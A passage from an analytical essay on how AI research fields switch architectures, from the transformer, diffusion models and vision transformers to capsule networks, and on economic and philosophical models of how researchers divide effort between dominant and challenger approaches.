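| System | German, BLEU | French, BLEU | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
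| Convolutional system (ConvS2S) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Shazeer's mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is impressive because the base model beat the best ensemble with about a twenty-third of the compute and trained in 12 hours. The French result is less convincing, since the base model came last and the paper gives the big model's score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. At 41.0, the big model would still beat all the single models but lose to two of the three ensembles in the comparison. The team estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of chip.

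A gain of two BLEU was large for one paper, but it didn't prove that recurrent networks were obsolete. In 2018 a Google group that included several of the transformer's inventors published *The Best of Both Worlds*, which gave an LSTM system the training techniques and some of the components that had come with the transformer. The improved LSTM beat the transformer on both of these tests. Much of the transformer's advantage in translation quality therefore came from things that weren't specific to its architecture. Its lasting advantage was training speed, which became much more valuable when researchers started to train on far more text.

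### How GPT and BERT spread the design

For a few months after the transformer was published in June 2017, researchers kept using earlier methods. *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017) described a contest entry built from LSTMs with attention. But the transformer was easy to try, because Google released its code in a library called Tensor2Tensor, and Uszkoreit advertised that anyone could train a transformer with a few commands. The design also worked for tasks other than translation. With very little tuning, it outperformed all but one of the earlier systems at working out the grammatical structure of sentences. By the 2018 contest, most of the strong translation entries used it.

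The rest of language processing adopted the transformer because of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of ordinary text and then adapts to a particular task. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington made this popular in early 2018 with ELMo, which used LSTMs. In June 2018 four researchers at OpenAI published GPT, which used only the transformer's decoder. They trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to 12 tasks and set a new best result on nine. When they replaced the transformer with an LSTM and repeated the procedure, the average score fell by 5.6 points.

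In October 2018 four Google researchers released BERT, which uses the transformer's encoder rather than the decoder. During training they hid 15% of the tokens and had the network predict them from the words on both sides. BERT set records on 11 tasks, and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 80.5 against 72.8 for GPT. Google also published the trained weights, so a laboratory with one GPU could adapt the model without paying for the pretraining. Shazeer told The Batch he had been pleasantly surprised that one expensive model could be reused cheaply for many purposes. A year later Google was using BERT to process search queries.

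Most language researchers had probably moved to transformers by the end of 2019, roughly two and a half years after "Attention Is All You Need". They moved quickly because they already used attention, GPUs and the same benchmarks, and because pretraining gave them a reason to switch. Products took longer. In 2020 Google Translate adopted a transformer encoder but kept a recurrent decoder because it generated text faster and was about as good.

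### Diffusion models and the five quiet years

Image generation is a better example for anyone who believes in neglected ideas. From 2014 the leading method was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues developed in Montreal. It consists of two networks. A generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. They train against each other on

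min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E means the average. GANs produced sharp pictures, but training was temperamental, and a generator could settle on a few kinds of image that fooled its opponent. Researchers published hundreds of named variants.

In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed a quite different method, the diffusion model, inspired by the physics of particles spreading through a fluid. Random noise is added to an image gradually until the image is lost, and a network is trained to reverse the process step by step. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and runs all the reverse steps. The method worked, but GANs were soon producing much better pictures, and few people followed up the idea.

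Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford reached a closely related method by another route in 2019. The usual measure of generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images, so lower is better. Song and Ermon's model scored 25.3 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley brought this down to 3.17, just ahead of the 3.26 they listed for the best comparable GAN. Their main step was to simplify the training. They mix a clean image x₀ with noise ε,

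xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, and train the network to predict ε from xₜ. The error is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. There is no opponent, so training is much steadier than with a GAN.

In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI reported that diffusion also beat GANs on a harder benchmark, with an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, against 6.95 for the best GAN in their comparison. Within about 18 months OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the openly released Stable Diffusion all used diffusion, and most research on image generation had switched to it.

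Each of the important diffusion papers had two to four authors, and the community was tiny for about five years. Early work also needed little computing power. The CIFAR-10 model of 2020 trained in less than 11 hours on hardware comparable to eight GPUs, but Stable Diffusion, which a university group designed, took about 150,000 GPU-hours, supplied by the start-up Stability AI. Organisations with far more money popularised the method this small group had found.

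The field was probably not wrong to ignore diffusion at first in 2015, because GANs produced visibly better images and a diffusion model had to run its network up to a thousand times for each picture. But most of the components that Ho, Jain and Abbeel used had existed for two or three years by 2020, and a few more people working on the problem might well have combined them sooner.

### Vision transformers and the convolutional comeback

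Convolutional networks had led computer vision since AlexNet in 2012. In October 2020 twelve Google researchers, again including Uszkoreit, applied a nearly standard transformer to images. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and comparing each one with every other would take about 2.5 billion scores. The team instead cut the picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a word, which reduced the number of scores to about 38,000.

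Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, this vision transformer did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million of Google's private images, the largest model labelled 88.6% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 87.5% for Google's best convolutional network trained on the same collection. It also used about a quarter as much compute. Other groups soon found ways to train vision transformers on public data. By 2022 vision transformers were the default choice for much new work in vision, although it's hard to say exactly when most researchers had switched.

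The comparison was flawed because many of the baseline convolutional networks still had training recipes from 2015. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues at Facebook and Berkeley modernised the standard ResNet-50 one step at a time. The new training recipe alone raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8%. Design changes, several of them copied from transformers, then raised it to 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a leading vision transformer that needed about the same computation per image.

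That left the possibility that transformers would pull ahead with more data. Samuel Smith and three colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2023 by pretraining convolutional networks on about four billion images. Their best model reached 90.4% on ImageNet, comparable to vision transformers with similar compute budgets. So transformers' original lead on this task, which had prompted the field to change architectures, seems to have come largely from better training and more compute.

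Switching to the transformer may still have been sensible. As Toews noted, researchers in language, vision and game-playing used to favour different methods, and the transformer brought these fields together. A laboratory that uses one architecture for text and images can share its software and its engineers' experience across both, and can train one model on both kinds of data. These benefits come as much from other people's use of the transformer as from its merits. A challenger would lack them at first, so matching the transformer's performance probably won't be enough to displace it.

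### Capsule networks, which didn't spread

In 2017, at the same conference as the transformer paper, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton presented capsule networks. All three worked at Google, and Hinton was the most famous person in the field, but that backing was not enough to get capsule networks widely adopted.

Hinton had long complained that convolutional networks detect the parts of an object but lose track of how they fit together. A capsule is a group of units whose output is a vector uᵢ. Its length gives the probability that some part, such as a stroke of a digit, is present, and its direction describes the part's position, size and tilt. Each capsule i predicts what every larger object j should look like if the part belongs to it:

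û(j|i) = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

The network averages the parts' predictions to get a first guess at each object, then gives more weight to the parts whose predictions agree with that guess. It repeats this a few times. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton called the procedure routing by agreement.

The capsule network excelled at handwritten digits, getting 0.25% of the MNIST test set wrong, and it coped well with digits that overlapped. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, its error was 10.6% even with seven models combined, while the best convolutional networks were below 4%. Many groups published variants over the next few years, but none became competitive on large photographs.

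One explanation is that capsules suited the hardware poorly. Routing repeats a loop inside a layer and uses operations that standard software handled badly. In 2019 two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, used capsules as their main example of an idea that runs needlessly slowly on existing tools. The other explanation is that the idea wasn't good enough. In the same year Inyoung Paik and colleagues found that routing often did worse than fixing the connections at equal or random strengths. This finding is more damaging, because faster software wouldn't make routing work better than fixed connections.

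### Why a list of winners misleads

Diffusion models and the neural networks of 2012 both came from small communities, but this doesn't show that breakthroughs generally do, because the examples in this section leave out nearly all the small communities that failed. Capsule networks are an easy failure to remember because Hinton worked on them, but most failures had no famous author and have no written history.

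An investor who looks only at past winners could back the type of community whose challengers are less likely to win. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that over ten years small communities produce 180 challengers, of which three win, and large communities produce 20, of which one wins. Small communities then account for three quarters of the winners, but their challengers have only a 1.7% chance of winning (3 in 180), compared with 5% (1 in 20) for challengers from large communities.

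A list made before anyone knew the outcome would be fairer, and a 2023 column by Toews provides one. It named five modified transformers that had already failed to gain adoption, among them Reformer, Linformer and Big Bird. It also named promising replacements, including Hyena (co-authored by Yoshua Bengio), Monarch Mixer, BiGS, MEGA and liquid neural networks. Three years later none has replaced the transformer, although the state-space line of work that includes Hyena has supplied layers for hybrid models. Toews picked the challengers that looked best, so the success rate among all challengers is presumably lower. But diffusion took about six years from its first paper to beat GANs on ImageNet, so three years is too short to rule out every replacement he named.

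Selection bias is a good argument against confidence in any one small group, but a much weaker argument against expecting at least one of them to succeed. If each of N challengers has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 95% when p is 1.7% and N is 180. Independence is the weak assumption here, because adding more challengers helps very little if they all fail for a shared reason, such as losing their advantage at large scale.

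### The cases side by side

The table below combines these cases with the earlier ones. "Est." marks a rough estimate based on the histories. All the community sizes are such estimates, because nobody counted the researchers. "Years in the minority" runs from an approach's first serious result, or from when it lost favour, until it began to win.

The size of the community that starts a shift doesn't predict how fast the shift goes once it begins. Vision researchers adopted deep networks about as quickly as language researchers adopted transformers, though deep networks came from a neglected minority and transformers came from the middle of the field. Community size seems to matter more for how long it takes a shift to begin. Nearly all the fast shifts began when a new method clearly won on a benchmark that users of the older method already respected, and those users could run the new method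 on equipment they already had.

| Case | Community before the shift (est.) | Team behind the key result | Resources | Years in the minority | Trigger | Speed of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI over perceptrons, 1960s | Dozens, at a few universities | Several laboratories | Most US military money for AI | About 10 (est.) | Funding, and no way to train hidden layers | 5 to 10 years (est.) |
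| Revival of neural networks, 1986 | Dozens | 3 | University posts and small grants | About 17 | Backpropagation | A few years, and only partial (est.) |
| Support vector machines over neural networks, 1990s | Dozens | 2 or 3 (est.) | A corporate laboratory | About 5 (est.) | Good results on small datasets, with guarantees | About 5 years (est.) |
| Deep networks in speech | Dozens | 11 on the joint paper | One university, then three large companies | About 15 (est.) | Lower error on Switchboard | About 3 years |
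| Deep networks in vision | Dozens to low hundreds | 3 | Two consumer graphics cards | About 17 (est.) | AlexNet's win on ImageNet | 1 to 2 years (est.) |
| Neural translation | Dozens, within a growing deep learning field | 3 | From one graphics card to Google's data centres | About 2 | Wins at WMT 2016 | 2 to 3 years |
| Transformer | Thousands using LSTMs or attention, but very few using attention alone | 8 | Google, with 8 GPUs for the final run | About 1 | Better translation for less compute, then BERT | About 2.5 years (est.) |
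| Diffusion models | A handful of teams | 2 to 4 on each paper | Universities, then OpenAI and start-ups | 5 to 6 | Better FID than GANs on ImageNet | 1 to 2 years (est.) |
| Vision transformers | Thousands using transformers, but few of them in vision | 12 | Google's chips and 300 million private images | About 1 (est.) | Slightly higher accuracy for a quarter of the compute | About 2 years (est.) |
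| Capsule networks | Dozens | 3 | Google | Still in the minority | None | Did not spread |
| Cyc | One long-running project | Dozens (est.) | Corporate and government money | Since the 1990s | None | Did not spread |

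## Models of how researchers choose between approaches

In most historical cases, researchers stayed with one method for a long time and then left it within two or three years. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how researchers choose what to work on, and some reproduce this pattern even though everyone in them behaves sensibly. The models can also be used to calculate how large a minority ought to work on alternatives to the dominant method, and how much smaller that minority will be in a field of ambitious people.

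### How a hundred researchers would divide themselves

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, began with the chemists of the 1780s, who had to choose between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 in the morning, and an experiment reverses the figures by the afternoon. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch to the new chemistry that day. Anyone in charge of the whole field would want some chemists working on each theory throughout. Kitcher also discusses continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move a continent, and he thinks it was good that a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway.

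Kitcher gives each approach a return function, p(n), which is its chance of success when n researchers work on it. In the simplest version, each new researcher adds less to that chance than the one before. The field then does best when the last researcher to join each approach adds the same amount, because otherwise it could gain by moving someone from one approach to another.

If everyone working on a successful approach is equally likely to get the credit, each researcher's expected share is p(n)/n, where p(n) is the chance that an approach with n researchers succeeds. Researchers who want credit will switch approaches until these shares are about equal. The field would benefit more if they compared how much one more researcher would raise each approach's chance of success.

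A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. There are 100 researchers and two prizes of equal value, one for success with the dominant approach and one for success with a challenger. With n researchers an approach succeeds with probability q(1 − e^(−n/30)), where q is the chance it would have with unlimited staff. Setting the two marginal contributions equal puts the best number on the dominant approach at

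n = 50 + 15 ln(q₁/q₂)

where q₁ belongs to the dominant approach and q₂ to the challenger. Credit-seekers settle where

q₁(1 − e^(−n/30)) / n = q₂(1 − e^(−m/30)) / m,  with m = 100 − n

This equation has no tidy solution, but it's easy to solve by trial and error.

| q₁, dominant | q₂, challenger | Best split | Credit-seekers' split | Challenger's chance, best split | Challenger's chance, credit-seekers |
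|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 66 to 34 | 94 to 6 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 58 to 42 | 71 to 29 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 56 to 44 | 67 to 33 | 46% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 69 to 31 | 100 to 0 | 16% | 0% |

In the top row, the challenger should have 34 researchers but gets about six. At that split, each researcher expects about 0.009 of a prize. But the last person to join the dominant approach adds only 0.0013 to its chance of success and takes the rest of their expected share from colleagues. The last to join the challenger adds about 0.008 to its chance, six times as much.

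When the dominant approach's prospects fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the best split hardly changes, but the number of credit-seekers on the challenger rises from six to 29. Credit-seekers therefore switch in large numbers when returns fall, and far too few work on the challenger before then. A jump in the challenger's own prospects has a similar effect (third row), and this is closer to what happened after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. In the bottom row, the challenger is only slightly worse than in the top row, yet nobody works on it. Even the first person to try it, who would not have to share the prize, would expect only about 0.0082 of a prize, slightly less than the 0.0087 that each person on the crowded dominant approach expects.

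In the example, the challenger's chance is only 5% while its community is small, and it reaches 19% or 40% only after the community has grown to about 30% of the field. This is a problem for the view that a tiny community will find the transformer's successor while transformers are still improving quickly. But the example treats researchers as interchangeable. If a few people have an unusual skill, as the people who could train deep networks did before 2012, six of them may accomplish much more than six newcomers.

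Kitcher's conclusion was more optimistic. If all 100 researchers chose the more promising method, the expected number of prizes in the top row would be 0.87, compared with 0.92 for credit-seekers and 1.00 for a perfect planner. Seeking credit therefore recovers about a third of what the field loses when everyone chooses the same method. Kitcher also found that credit-seekers come close to the ideal when the two approaches have similar prospects. Michael Strevens extended the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this rule is especially good at spreading researchers efficiently across programmes, because it makes crowded programmes less attractive. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he examined several ways the rule can fail and leave far too many people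 on one programme.

The obvious weakness of these models is how much they assume researchers know. Each scientist must know every project's chance of success and, as Weisberg (2010) complained in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, what every other scientist is doing. Kitcher anticipated this objection, arguing that scientists do have a rough sense of when too many people are working on a method, and that his probabilities only make this more exact. His argument seems fair for a mature method but is less convincing for a challenger to the transformer, because hardly anyone knows whether its q is 0.3 or 0.03, and finding out is a large part of the work.

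### When one defector isn't enough

Many approaches also need a critical mass. One person with a new architecture has to write the software, find the right training settings and build the baselines, and may have nothing to show until others have done some of this too. Kitcher's second return function covers this case. Success comes slowly at first, speeds up as people join and levels off once the approach has K researchers:

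p(n) = q(3n²/K² − 2n³/K³)  for n below K,  and p(n) = q above it

In a variant with the same 100 researchers and the same q values of 0.9 and 0.3, 20 people are enough to realise an approach's full potential. Any split with at least 20 people on each approach is then ideal. If everyone starts on the dominant approach, each person's share is 0.009. Someone who switches to the other approach alone expects about 0.002, so nobody switches, even though 80 of the 100 are adding nothing.

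But suppose the head of a laboratory can take four colleagues along. Each of the five then expects slightly more than 0.009, and a sixth person would do better still by joining them. People keep joining until the split is 75 to 25, one of the ideal splits. Five people moving together are therefore enough to take the community from no progress to the best possible outcome. Kitcher concluded that some autocracy in laboratories can be good for science, since a director who decides where a whole group works can start a shift that no single member could.

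This model fits the history of neural networks fairly well. The main effect of the 2004 Canadian programme may have been to keep a scattered group of about 15 researchers who believed in neural networks above critical mass. The model also suggests that counting everyone who works on challengers to the transformer could be misleading, because a hundred people spread across fifty architectures may all be in groups below critical mass.

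### Hot areas and distant payoffs

Economists reach a similar result for companies. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, have a simple case with two researchers and two problems, one worth more than the other. One researcher solves a problem with probability p and two solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work. A planner would put both on the valuable problem only if

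(q − p) · z_H ≥ p · z_L

where z_H and z_L are the values of the two problems. Competitors who split the winnings both choose it whenever

½ · q · z_H ≥ p · z_L

If p is 0.5 and the researchers work independently, q is 0.75. The planner then wants both of them on the hot problem only when it is worth at least twice as much as the other, whereas the competitors both choose it once it is worth a third more.

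Timing makes the waste larger. When one team solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources moving to another, and the winner doesn't take that into account. Competitors also move too quickly. They crowd into every good problem until it is no better than the rest, so nobody gains by leaving one for later, whereas a planner would. Hopenhayn and Squintani think these timing effects can be orders of magnitude more important than simple crowding. In their model, competition wastes so much that all the research together is worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem anyone solves.

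Patents don't help, because they give rights over solutions and the trouble is that nobody owns the problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less profitable lines instead, through grants, prizes or academic tenure. They also note that a hot area can be unglamorous, consisting of small improvements in a very fertile field, which is a reasonable description of work on the transformer. Their model fits this case imperfectly, because it assumes that solving one problem doesn't affect the value of the others, but a successor to the transformer would destroy much of the value of earlier improvements.

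Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) models why companies neglect alternative technologies that everyone expects to need one day. Suppose a company improves an alternative now, but customers won't want it for ten years. In the meantime, other companies can build on the improvement and release better versions. If, for illustration, the chance of this is 20% each year, the original version has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of still leading when customers arrive. The early work may be essential to what people eventually buy, but the company that did it will probably earn nothing from it. So companies favor technologies that pay today, and research is less diverse than it should be.

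The transformer's history makes it plausible that rivals would soon benefit from a company's discovery. Google published the design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it within a year. A company that found the successor might keep it secret for a while, but it could hardly count on doing so for ten years.

Acemoglu's partial remedy is diversity among researchers. Some will work on an alternative because they like it or are good at it, even when it doesn't maximise anyone's profit. He thinks this benefits economic growth. Hinton and his colleagues, whose work on neural networks eventually succeeded, would be good examples, but so would Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project fell short of its goals.

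### How a field gets locked in

In the models so far, each extra researcher makes an approach less attractive. Often extra researchers make it more attractive, because more users bring better software, more trained people and more published tricks. W. Brian Arthur modelled such increasing returns in 1989. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person's payoff is a basic value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology.

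Suppose people value their favourite of two technologies, A and B, at 5 points more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. While neither is far ahead, everyone picks their favourite, so the lead wanders like a running count of coin tosses. Once A is ahead by more than 50 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, and everybody chooses it from then on. One of the two is certain to win this way eventually, after about 2,500 arrivals on average, and which one wins is pure luck. The winner can be the technology that would have been worse in the long run, because nobody in the model looks further ahead than their own choice.

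Robin Cowan applied the idea to nuclear power in 1990. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary "light" water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Cowan argued that many engineers had considered this design inferior to others, such as reactors using heavy water or gas and graphite. But the US Navy had chosen light water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. Light water therefore had a long head start when a market for civilian power appeared, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready.

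Other economists doubt that such cases are common. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that if a better technology exists and people know it is better, somebody can make money by paying for the switch. This objection is strong in AI, where a company about to spend a billion dollars on a training run would save about $900 million with an architecture whose compute-equivalent gain was 10, enough to pay for a lot of new software. Lock-in should therefore protect the transformer mainly against challengers whose advantage is small or can't be demonstrated without first spending the money.

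Sara Hooker, then at Google, described a version of lock-in specific to computing in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades because ordinary processors were poor at the huge matrix multiplications they need, and the programming languages of the time, such as LISP, suited symbolic AI. That changed with the arrival of graphics chips (GPUs). Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

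Hooker worries that losing the hardware lottery puts ideas at a growing disadvantage. In the past, almost everyone used general-purpose processors, which ran unusual ideas about as poorly as any others. Today's AI chips are built around the operations that current networks use, and by Hooker's figures a new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Chip designers won't spend that on an architecture nobody uses. Researchers therefore choose approaches that run well on existing chips, and manufacturers keep designing chips for those approaches.

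It's hard to say how many good ideas have lost this way, because nobody builds chips to test them. A slow idea isn't necessarily a good one. Later tests of capsule networks, one of Hooker's examples, found that their central mechanism often worked no better than fixed connections.

The LSTM was also locked in by these standards in 2016. It had the software, the skilled people and the commercial systems, but the transformer quickly displaced it because the transformer used the same learning method and made better use of the same GPUs. So the field is probably locked in more to the chips and backpropagation than to any single architecture. A new architecture that is also mostly matrix multiplication can be adopted fairly easily, especially as part of a hybrid model. An approach that needs different chips and a different learning method faces lock-in much more like the kind Cowan described for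 nuclear reactors.

### What a field gains and loses by agreeing

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) weigh the benefits of a field unifying on one architecture against the costs. They doubt most of the grander benefits. Physicists value unified theories because the things they describe are made of the same particles, but transformers and brains have little in common, and nobody designed the transformer to resemble a brain. Using one architecture for every task also doesn't explain why it works. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept with little argument that shared tools are a benefit, since a vision researcher can now quickly borrow methods from a language paper.

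Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute the difficulty of switching approaches mainly to path dependency. Researchers have spent years developing software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch and acquiring a feel for how to make neural networks behave. Someone who tries a different approach has neither, so the attempt takes more time and effort, is more frustrating and is less likely to win an audience. Each decision to stay with the current approach makes the next one easier. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that researchers could find out whether the alternatives are better only by investing similar time and energy in them.

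Two of their examples support the claim that a field's path is partly arbitrary, but are poor evidence that a field can't leave its path. One is metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two things are. After allowing for the growth in compute, researchers found that a decade of new methods had brought very little progress. The other is the comeback of convolutional networks in vision. In both cases, people moved to newer methods too readily because nobody had tuned the old ones properly. If anything, this suggests that AI researchers switch quite easily when a new method tops a benchmark.

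Scientists who use machine learning also lose a check on their results when every method is a transformer, because they can trust a result more if several unrelated methods agree on it. This is a good reason to keep working on alternatives even if none will ever be the best, but it doesn't help predict where the successor will come from.

The benefits of unification generally come immediately and go to the people who decide whether to conform, while the costs are uncertain and fall on the field as a whole. Kitcher's model has the same mismatch, so a field left to itself probably won't keep as many alternatives as it needs.

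### News that travels too fast

Communication can also narrow a field. Kevin Zollman's work, including a 2010 paper, models scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses whichever currently looks better, records how often it works, and updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If the better method happens to do badly early on and everyone hears about it, they may all abandon the method, and then no new results can correct the mistake.

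Zollman compared fully connected communities, in which every scientist talks to every other, with rings, in which each scientist hears from only two others. According to Weisberg's summary, the rings reached the truth more often, but the fully connected communities were faster when they succeeded, about five times as fast with ten scientists. Slow communication helps because some scientists haven't yet heard about discouraging results and keep testing.

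One of Zollman's examples is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause most ulcers.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 that poor communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, where the problem is hard because there are few scientists, each collects little data, and one method is only slightly better than the other. Outside that range, more communication saves time without reducing accuracy.

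An unlucky start can lead researchers to abandon a slightly better method, but hardly ever one that is clearly better. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 51%. In a batch of 1,000 trials, the new method will look worse than the old one about 26% of the time. If the new method works 55% of the time, it will look worse in fewer than one in a thousand such batches.

Whether AI is in the narrow range depends on what kind of advantage the new architecture has. Researchers would be very unlikely to miss one that needed a tenth of the transformer's compute at every scale. But one whose advantage grows with compute might look only about 1% better in the small experiments most researchers can afford, and a few discouraging reports could be enough to make them abandon it. AI researchers are in constant contact, since they post papers online before journals review them and discuss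 them the same day. The secrecy of the large companies may help a little, because a laboratory that doesn't know a rival has given up on an idea may try it again.

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) modelled copying in another way. Its scientists wander over a hilly surface on which each point is a way of doing research and its height is the importance of what that research would find. Followers, who are drawn towards places others have already explored, did worse than scientists who ignored each other completely. Mavericks, who avoid such places, did far better than both, and adding some mavericks made the followers more productive. J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson reported in 2015 that errors had led to some of these conclusions, and that deliberately looking for novelty need not be the best strategy.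 Their findings weaken what seemed a strong argument for rewarding unconventional people. The model also makes it no harder for mavericks to step onto unexplored ground than onto familiar ground, which is plainly untrue for a researcher leaving the transformer.

The newest worry is that researchers will copy one another through AI tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates communities of 100 researchers. A research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, half of them computational, and in the main results the value of each decision depends on nine of the others. When a researcher asks the AI tool for advice, it recommends the computational choices of whoever is doing best at that moment, regardless of the researcher's other ten decisions.

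Across a thousand runs per setting, this advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when the computational decisions were largely independent of the rest and researchers asked for help in moderation. When the two halves were closely linked, heavy use made the results worse. Communities whose members could already handle 15 of the 20 decisions themselves often gained at first but ended up behind, because everyone settled on a decent strategy too early. Advice tailored to each researcher's other choices worked much better and, when used sparingly, hardly reduced variety.

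The simulation models scientists who use AI tools in their research, not AI researchers choosing an architecture, so it applies to the transformer only by analogy. The analogy is plausible because an assistant that recommends current best practice to everyone will mostly recommend a transformer. Choices about architecture, chips and training method also depend heavily on one another, and uniform advice did the most damage in the simulation when choices were interdependent in this way.

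### Paying people to explore

If researchers avoid risky approaches because of how others judge and pay them, changing those incentives should change which approaches they choose. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso concludes that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate or even reward early failure, and to pay for long-term success.

In a simple case, a familiar method has a 50% chance of success each year. A new method has a 30% chance of being one that always works and a 70% chance of being one that never does, and a one-year trial is enough to find out which. Over one year, the familiar method is better, with 0.5 expected successes against 0.3. Over five years, a researcher who tries the new method and goes back if it fails can expect 2.9 successes, compared with 2.5 for one who never tries it. Trying the new method is therefore the better choice over five years,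 but a researcher who does so has a 70% chance of failing the first annual review.

Funders have trouble telling whether a project failed because it was risky or because the scientist didn't work hard. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) model this as a hidden-action problem, in which nobody can directly observe the scientist's effort or the project's risk. Rewarding results encourages effort, but it also makes safe projects more attractive. Protecting scientists from the consequences of failure may lead them to choose riskier projects but work less.

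Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso tested the theory in 2011 with two American funders of biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports people rather than projects. At the time, its appointments lasted five years, the first review was fairly lenient, and anyone it dropped received two more years of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically paid for a specific project over three to five years and was less forgiving at renewal. The study compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants.

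After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. The keywords of their papers also changed more, which suggests that they were trying new subjects. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso read this as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks, and were not simply rising stars whom HHMI had spotted early.

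The rise in hits is impressive, but the rise in flops is weaker evidence than it sounds. Total output rose in about the same proportion, so the share of papers that flopped seems to have barely changed. HHMI also didn't choose its investigators at random, and it gave them more money and prestige as well as more patience. The comparison adjusts for past record, but HHMI's panels may have noticed promise that a list of publications doesn't show. The results fit the theory that patience encourages exploration, and patience probably explains some of the effect, but nobody knows how much.

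Paying scientists to change direction appears to be expensive. Kyle Myers estimated from NIH data that it takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to change a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which he calls a qualitatively small difference (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). The Canadian programme that kept neural network researchers in contact reportedly cost less than $70,000 per member per year. The comparison is loose, because those members had salaries from elsewhere and the fields are different. Still, it suggests that a funder who wants more people working on alternatives to the transformer would do better to support researchers who already want to do this work than to try to convert others.

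## Where AI papers, jobs and money go now

If AI researchers behave like the credit-seekers in Kitcher's model, too few of them are working on challengers while transformers are still improving. Counting the people on each side would be a way to check this, but the main statistical studies of AI papers don't do so. They measure how varied the subjects are, how many papers concern language models and where researchers publish, which is only indirect evidence of how many people are looking for a new architecture.

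### Has the field become narrower?

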